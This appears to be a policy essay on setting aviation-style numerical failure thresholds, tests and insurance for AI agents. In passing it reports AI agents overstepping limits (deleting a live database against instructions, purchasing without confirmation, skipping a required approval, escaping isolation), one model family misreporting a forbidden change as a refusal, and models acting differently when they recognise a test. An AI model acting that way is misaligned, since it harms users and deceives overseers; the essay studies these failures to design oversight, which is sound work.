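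The federal measures are voluntary. A June 2026 executive order told agencies to develop a classified benchmark that decides which models count as "covered". Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, according to Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026). The benchmark presumably has a cut-off score, but a high score leads to government review, not a ban on release. In September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord advocates steps similar to Anthropic's "embedded evaluators", outside experts with much the same access as employees.

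| Measure | Main requirement | Numbers it sets |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Define acceptable risk and stay within it | None for risk; companies choose their own levels |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and report incidents | Catastrophe: over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident; 15 days to report |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report incidents | Applies above $500 million in revenue; 72 hours to report; fines up to $1 million for a first violation |
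| Illinois SB 315 | Similar, plus independent audits | One audit a year from 2028 |
| White House accord | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | Deadline of 31 December 2026; minimum standards for internal controls due a month later |

None of these numbers limits how often an agent may fail. California's definition of catastrophe sets how severe the harm must be but not how likely it may be, whereas a target level of safety in aviation must specify both severity and probability. The definition also leaves out harm that builds up gradually. If an agent caused 1,000 separate accidents that injured one person each, none would count as a catastrophe.

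Audits will be less useful without a rate to measure against. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised and whether its managers signed the right documents. But if the company promised only to make a "strong argument" for safety, the auditor has to judge the argument, and two competent auditors could disagree.

### How researchers measure agents' reliability

The best-known measure of agents is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR also publishes a figure for 80% success, which can be much lower. For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, METR estimated 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%. Newer models often finish software tasks that would take a person a day or more.

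METR fits a curve in which the odds of success fall steadily each time the task length doubles. Extending the curve for Opus 4.5 gives a horizon of about two minutes at 95% success and about seven seconds at 99%. METR's tasks don't support such precise figures so far from the middle of the curve, and the real horizons may be much longer. But an agent with a time horizon of several hours can still make frequent mistakes on short tasks.

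Success on one attempt also doesn't show whether an agent would succeed again. Some researchers therefore run each task several times and count it only if every attempt succeeds. Suppose one agent has a 90% chance of succeeding at each task, while another always succeeds at 90% of tasks and always fails at the rest. Both average 90%, but over eight attempts the first would succeed every time on only about 43% of tasks, and the second on 90%. The second is easier to work with because its users can learn which tasks to do themselves.

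*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) treats this consistency as one of four parts of an agent's reliability, along with robustness (coping when conditions change), predictability (recognising when it is likely to fail) and safety (how bad the failures are). The paper takes the four from engineering fields in which failures can kill. The FAA's drone tests cover similar ground, since the long series of ordinary flights checks consistency and the deliberate motor and radio failures check robustness. The paper concludes that making a model more capable does not automatically make it more reliable, so developers need to measure reliability separately.

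An agent's average success rate is a poor measure of its safety because it counts every failure equally. An agent that stops and asks for help on one task in five has an 80% success rate. Most businesses would still prefer it to an agent that finishes 99.99% of its tasks but deletes a customer's records on the remaining one in 10,000. At a million tasks a day, the second agent would delete records about 100 times a day.

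Ordinary benchmarks are also too small to find an agent that takes a severe action, such as a deletion, once in 10,000 tasks. A 200-task test has about a 2% chance of including one. By the 3/n rule, 200 tasks without a severe action show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1.5%. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 tasks without a severe action.

Unlike a drone, an AI model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its risk report and says that such awareness may be more common than it believes. A long clean record in testing is weaker evidence if the agent could tell it was being tested.

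### What insurers will cover

Insurers have a financial reason to estimate failure rates, because premiums have to cover the expected claims. Many have started to exclude AI from their coverage instead. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability. A business whose policy contains such an exclusion would have to pay for its agent's mistakes itself.

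AI agents are hard to insure because one fault can cause losses at many businesses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss. It expects to pay $10 million a year, and if the losses are independent, its payout will exceed $20 million less than once in 500 years. But if all 1,000 businesses use the same model, a bad update could cause losses at all of them together. If the chance of that is 1% a year, the average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer would have to pay $1 billion at once.

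A few start-ups do offer insurance. AIUC audits agents against its own standard and insures those that pass, so the audit becomes a private condition of deployment for any business that won't use an uninsured agent. Armilla sells a policy through Lloyd's of London that pays when an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. In 2025 the Financial Times reported the hypothetical example of a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%.

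Armilla's policy is unusual because a measured failure rate determines whether it pays out. But the rate is an average, and it is compared with the system's own past performance. A chatbot that had always been wrong 15% of the time would not trigger a payment, and an agent that deleted the records of one customer in 10,000 might never raise the average enough to trigger one.

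## Could aviation-style thresholds work for AI agents?

If regulators treated AI agents like drones, they would count deletions and other destructive actions separately from ordinary mistakes and set a maximum rate for them. The agent's maker, or the business using it, would have to show that its rate was low enough before anyone released the agent or widened its use. This kind of condition is called a deployment gate. It looks workable for agents whose damage people can limit and undo, but much less so for general models that could help someone cause a catastrophe, because nobody can measure the chance of that happening.

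### Translating the parts

| Drone rules | Equivalent for an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Flight hour | A task, or an action that changes something |
| Loss of control | An unauthorised or irreversible action |
| Population density below | Value and reach of the systems the agent can touch |
| Parachute | Backups and spending limits |
| Concept of operations | A list of permitted tasks, tools and accounts |

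An agent that answers an email and an agent that rebuilds a website both complete one task, but the second has far more chances to break something. When tasks differ that much, it makes more sense to count actions that change something than to count tasks, just as a sidewalk robot's road crossings are a better measure than its miles.

*Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that a chatbot's wrong answer does no harm until somebody acts on it, whereas an agent's wrong action has already changed something. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* mentions an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

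Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, separates irreversible actions that the software cannot undo, such as deleting a record or sending a message, from those that skip a required approval. The second kind is less obvious. Someone can reset a database field afterwards, but the change was still made without approval. A gate should count both kinds. It should also count what *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that configure computer networks, calls a dangerous success, in which the agent sets up the new service correctly but damages an existing one. An ordinary benchmark would score that as a pass.

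SORA assesses a drone's whole route by its most densely populated part. Applied to AI agents, the same rule would base the assessment on the most valuable system an agent has permission to change, even if it rarely uses that permission. An agent that works mostly on a test copy of a database but can also change a payment system would be treated like a drone that flies mostly over empty fields but crosses a city.

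Backups, like parachutes, reduce the harm from a mistake after it happens. A spending limit is more like the weight and speed caps on sidewalk robots, because it limits the size of each mistake and an inspector can check it without statistics. But small mistakes still add up, and an agent with a $100 limit per payment that makes one wrong payment in every 1,000 tasks could lose up to $1 million a day if it does 10 million tasks a day.

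A list of permitted tasks helps only if something enforces it. *ANI-Gamut* and Khurdi measure what agents do when they are free to break a rule, but a developer can also write ordinary code that blocks a forbidden action every time. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) argues for such checks after testing a cheap model as an airline's customer service agent. The model succeeded on about 30% of attempts but got all five attempts right on only 8% of tasks, and no error message appeared when it broke the airline's policy. A coded check would have stopped only the violations that its developer anticipated.

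### A gate with numbers

The figures here are illustrative, and no regulator has proposed them. Suppose the limit is one lasting harm per 100,000 tasks. *ANI-Gamut* suggests a similar figure as the highest acceptable chance of damaging an existing network service, because network operators traditionally aim for 99.999% reliability. It found no current system close to that standard.

The calculation follows SORA's:

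permitted destructive actions per task = target harms per task ÷ chance that a destructive action causes lasting harm

| Deployment | Chance of lasting harm | Destructive actions permitted | Clean tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live data, no backups | 1 in 1 | 1 in 100,000 tasks | 300,000 |
| Live data, with backups that prevent 99 harms in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 tasks | 3,000 |
| The same backups, with nine in ten destructive actions hitting test data | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 tasks | 300 |

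The last column uses the 3/n rule at 95% confidence. Good backups cut the test to a hundredth of its length, so businesses have a strong incentive to install them, just as drone companies do to fit parachutes.

The business would also have to show that its backups fail less than once in 100 times. That takes about 300 successful restorations in a row, which is far less work than running 297,000 extra tasks. The restorations also have to cover the kinds of damage the agent does. An agent with permission to delete a database may have permission to delete its backups too. If one destructive action in 20 also destroyed the backups, the chance of such an action causing lasting harm would rise from 1% to about 6%, and the test would grow from 3,000 failure-free tasks to about 18,000.

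A limit per task doesn't cap total harm, and neither does Europe's limit per flight hour. At 10 million tasks a day, one harm per 100,000 tasks is 100 harms a day. A regulator that would accept only one harm a week across all customers would need a limit of one per 70 million tasks. With the same backups, the agent could take a destructive action at most once in 700,000 tasks, and the clean test would need 2.1 million tasks.

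Scale also makes a short clean record less reassuring. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, calculated that a program that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running for as long again, if the tester started with no opinion about it. After 3,000 clean tasks, there is an even chance of a failure within the next 3,000. A service handling 10 million tasks a day completes 3,000 in 26 seconds. A sensible maker would therefore widen its release in steps, as in the British drone guidance, each small enough that a failure affects few people.

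Different harms need different limits. According to *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), aviation guidance allows a minor failure, such as one that causes passengers discomfort, once per 1,000 flight hours, and a catastrophic failure once per billion. A regulator of agents could likewise allow a misfiled document once in 1,000 tasks and a permanent loss of customer records only once in 10 million. It would then have to add the limits together. The US once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three rocket launch dangers (debris, toxic gas and blast), and later replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million.

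Khurdi's results suggest that agents would struggle to pass the gate. Khurdi ran nine models on 20 business tasks, 2,128 runs in all, and compared the database before and after each run. In one task, the agent should have stopped to wait for a committee to approve a change. Models from all six families tested sometimes made the change anyway. The most capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, did so in 5 of 32 runs and caused no damage on the other tasks. It therefore caused damage in 5 of its 224 runs, or about 2%, which is about 20 times the rate permitted even with backups. Khurdi built the tasks around opportunities to do damage, so the rate in everyday use is probably much lower, and newer models may do better.

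No model damaged the database on every run of any task. A single run of the approval task would miss Opus's problem 84% of the time, and a tester would need 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

### What researchers have proposed

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) makes the general case for risk thresholds, which are limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. A company that sets its limit in advance can't decide after the tests that whatever it found is acceptable. It can also measure very different dangers in one unit, such as expected deaths, and so spend its safety budget where it prevents the most harm. The regulator doesn't need to prescribe particular safeguards, which could soon become outdated.

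They worry most that estimates of AI risk are unreliable, and that a company facing a risk limit has a reason to produce low ones. One remedy they suggest is to ask different assessors about separate steps of, say, a biological attack, which makes it harder for anyone to bias the overall estimate. They also warn against counting only the risk a company adds to what its rivals already cause, since every company could then use the others' recklessness to excuse its own.

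Koessler and colleagues concluded that companies should use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and that neither kind of estimate should decide a release on its own. That is still good advice for general models, but it is too cautious for a narrow agent whose destructive actions a tester can count.

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that a public body set an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it covers. A statistical test would then show whether a system meets that limit, without access to the system's internals. This has the advantage of separating the political choice of a limit from the engineering work of checking it. But the paper's test is a poor fit for agents. It makes small random changes to an input and estimates how often they would flip the system's answer, assuming that certain scores follow a normal distribution. That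 assumption can fail for language models, and the test measures changed answers rather than harmful actions, such as deleting a database.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* suggests that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a pilot to real work, with stricter minimums for agents that act without human review. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten can still be a useful assistant if a person checks its work. If a reviewer caught nine in ten destructive actions before they took effect, the threshold could allow ten times as many attempts, as long as the reviewer kept paying attention.

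The other main proposal is the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Safety cases are common in aviation and nuclear power, but *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that they normally depend on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, which agents tend to lack. Limiting an agent to a short list of permitted tasks would at least give it clear boundaries.

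*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a safety case for a coding agent at a firm called RobotCorp. The top claim is that the agent, including any updates, has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. At 1,000 tasks a day, that limit is one such harm per 900 million tasks, and proving it by testing alone would take 2.7 billion tasks without one. The argument therefore has to rest mostly on controls that limit the damage. In the example those controls don't exist yet, so the case is only that RobotCorp could justify deployment once it had built and tested them.

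Safety cases and numerical gates work well together. The gate sets a threshold for what testers can measure, and developers use the safety case to explain why the test resembles real use and why the backups would survive whatever the agent does.

### Can testing show a low enough rate?

Flight tests can't show the one-in-a-billion failure rates expected of airliners, and two papers from 1993 found the same problem with software. Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that waiting for a single failure could take over a million years. Littlewood and Strigini added that a record of finding and fixing bugs doesn't help much, because the remaining bugs are the ones that rarely appear. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

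Aviation regulators didn't solve this problem for software. Littlewood and Strigini quote certification guidance that set no numerical limit for software errors, because the available methods for estimating them weren't trustworthy, and relied on good engineering practice instead. Levy and Perl cite the one-in-a-billion standard as proof that regulators can verify numerical limits for very complex systems, but regulators had given up on verifying one for the software in those systems.

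Britain's nuclear guidelines offer a better model. They set 1 in 10,000 as the lowest chance of failure that could be claimed for safety-critical software each time the plant needed it, so plants needed separate safety systems to reduce the risk further. Similarly, the gate with backups requires the agent to meet a failure rate that testers can demonstrate, and relies on the backups to reduce the remaining risk.

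Agents are also much easier to test than drones. Butler and Finelli allowed one exception to their argument, for systems that rarely receive inputs in use but can run much faster in tests. At a tenth of a second per test, testers could test a system that handles only one input a month to a one-in-a-billion standard in 16 days. Agents can't work that fast, but a developer can run many copies at once. At ten minutes a task, 1,000 copies would finish 300,000 tasks in about two days. Fifty drones would need about 20 months to fly 300,000 hours.

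Checking the results may take longer than producing them. Khurdi found that one family of models made the forbidden change while reporting a refusal, so graders reading only the transcripts would have recorded a safe refusal. Comparing the database before and after catches this, but the method only detects damage that leaves a trace in a system the tester controls. Unless a test also records every outgoing message, it could easily miss an agent that sent confidential data to the wrong person.

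### One model, millions of copies

Copies of an agent usually share one model, so a web page that causes one copy to fail will probably cause the others to fail too. These linked failures make agents hard to insure. They also weaken a threshold based on the average rate of harm, because many harms can happen at once while the average stays within the limit.

Drones, sidewalk robots and robotaxis have the same problem. The FAA required tests in which several drones fail at once. After a crash, companies and regulators have relied on pauses and recalls. The equivalent for AI agents is to stop them automatically when several copies fail in the same way, and to release each new version gradually. Testers should also use a wider range of tasks, since 3,000 runs of the same 30 tasks reveal little about other situations.

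A second model that checks the agent's actions would help less than multiplying their error rates suggests, because inputs that make one program fail tend to make others fail too. Littlewood and Strigini explain this for separately written versions of the same software, and Butler and Finelli found no good grounds for assuming that such versions fail independently. Suppose the agent attempts a destructive action once in 1,000 tasks and the checker misses one in 100. If the checker's misses were independent of the agent's errors, one destructive action would get through per 100,000 tasks. If the checker instead missed 30% of the agent's destructive actions, one would get through per 3,300 tasks or so. Backups stored under a separate account don't have this weakness, because they don't have to interpret the input.

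### Attackers, and agents that recognise a test

A failure rate measured in testing applies only if inputs arrive roughly as they did in the test. An attacker looks for the one input in a million that makes the agent delete something, then uses it every time. Small formatting changes can be enough. Levy and Perl cite research in which such changes switched leading models between refusing and complying with harmful requests in 5% to 20% of cases.

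To guard against jamming, the FAA cut drones' satellite signals during tests and failed any drone that then lost control. This covers a missing signal whatever its cause, but not a false one. Levy and Perl leave attackers out of their certificate, as aviation's standards for accidental faults do. A gate for agents should also leave out attackers and say so, because a company could otherwise present a low accident rate as proof of security. Protection against attackers has to come from limits that hold whatever the agent tries to do, such as coded checks, small spending limits and accounts with few permissions. Security testers can report separately how long a skilled attacker needs to get past these limits.

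Drones offer no guidance on models that behave better when they recognise a test. A partial remedy is to build the test from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes replaying conversations from an earlier model with its successor, then comparing the predicted rates of misbehaviour with those seen after release. The two correlated strongly (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). Where the real rate changed by at least half, the replay predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time. A new model should also be less likely to recognise a test built from real conversations than one built from invented ones.

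This evidence covers misbehaviour common enough to measure after release. It is little help in detecting a model that behaves well until a rare opportunity arises, and no number of clean tasks could rule out such a model. This matters less for agents with narrow permissions, because their opportunities are small, but it is the strongest reason to distrust the gate for an agent with broad access.

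### Updates and fixes

A software update can invalidate the evidence from earlier tests, as Amazon found with its drones. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no upper limit to the damage a bad fix can do. This problem looks worse for AI agents because companies update their models often, but companies can also repeat the test much faster. A thousand copies would finish the 3,000-task test in half an hour. Before every update, a company could test the new version on fresh tasks, with the backups unchanged, and require it to pass without counting earlier versions' results.

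Companies will also find and fix failures during testing. The FAA had to decide whether one failure should make an applicant restart testing from zero. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for agents that fail in many different ways. The rule tracks how often testing still turns up new kinds of failure and ends testing once the chance of finding another in the next session is low enough. The idea comes from counting species. If many of the animals seen so far belong to species seen only once, the next animal may well belong to a new species too.

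They tried the rule on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds. On average, it took about 3,000 sessions to establish with 95% confidence that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. If no failures had appeared, 30 sessions would have been enough. The rule therefore gives developers a principled point at which to stop looking for new kinds of failure, but 10% is far above the rates the gate requires, and the 538 kinds include trivial failures as well as serious ones. The rule also requires that the tasks in the test match those in real use, or differ from them in a known way.

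### Harms that nobody has counted

The gate's formula requires an estimate of how often a destructive action leads to lasting harm. A business can get one by restoring backups. Drone regulators could estimate the equivalent rate from the aircraft and the population under its route. For a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, each step between the model's answer and a death is uncertain, and there is hardly any record to check an estimate against.

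*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) tried to replace companies' differing thresholds for misuse with one measure, expected harm. It breaks each danger into scenarios, separates out the harm that would happen without AI, and links test scores to the harm that AI adds. In biology, it found too little evidence to set a number. Regulators in other industries disagree widely even with better data. Koessler and colleagues report that the accepted annual chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

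Multiplying probability by severity also stops working for the most extreme harms. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that the end of humanity would appear infinitely severe, so a release with even a negligible chance of causing it would appear infinitely risky. A regulator could avoid this by setting a maximum probability for such an event, but it would still need a way to estimate that probability. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends a lower tolerance for irreversible loss of control than for some other risks, and a safety case before each new stage. It concedes that developers can't yet build a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and that pauses will therefore probably be necessary.

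Testers can still measure some of the steps. For a dangerous task, such as an agent setting up its own computing infrastructure, they can start the agent at each stage and record whether it gets past. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates what testers can conclude when the agent never succeeds. If a task has four stages and the agent fails all ten attempts at each, testers can be 97.5% confident that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts, provided every failure sends it back to the start. If the agent keeps its progress, the same limit holds for only 10 attempts. Running the agent in an isolated environment that wipes its work after every failure therefore extends the limit to about 17 times as many attempts.

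The calculation requires that the agent never does better in real use than in the test, which testing can't confirm. The calculation can also be wrong when successes share a hidden cause. If an agent passes each of two stages 1% of the time, and the successes are independent, it passes both about once in 10,000 tries. If the same hidden condition, such as a leaked password, causes every success, it passes both once in 100 tries.

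### Where a numerical gate is plausible

A safety threshold is plausible for a customer service agent that can refund up to $50, a coding agent whose changes a developer can reverse, or a maintenance agent working on a database with separate backups. In each case testers can count the failures and the owner can cap the loss. The threshold should apply to the deployment, as SORA applies to an operation and not just to the drone, because the same model is far more dangerous with access to payments than without it. A business, its insurer or the regulator of its industry could set the limit. The model's maker would still have to watch for faults that affect many businesses at once, since each business would see only its own failures.

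The hardest cases lie between these agents and models that could cause a catastrophe. An agent that manages a hospital's records or a power company's network has a permitted task list and perhaps good backups, but some of the harm would happen before anyone restored the backups. A regulator could still require a clean test, give no credit for backups, and require a person to approve each irreversible action. Under the illustrative limit, the test would then be the 300,000-task version.

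Passing such a gate in one deployment is no evidence of how a general model will respond when a user asks for help with a pathogen, and backups can't reverse the deaths that could result. Capability thresholds, safety cases and access controls are poor substitutes for a measured rate, but they don't imply a precision that nobody has. Whether an agent counts as bounded also depends on containment. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated, and a regulator who relied on their assigned task would have classed them as harmless. Before counting an agent as bounded, a developer should have to show that the agent can't escape, by having skilled people try to break the containment.
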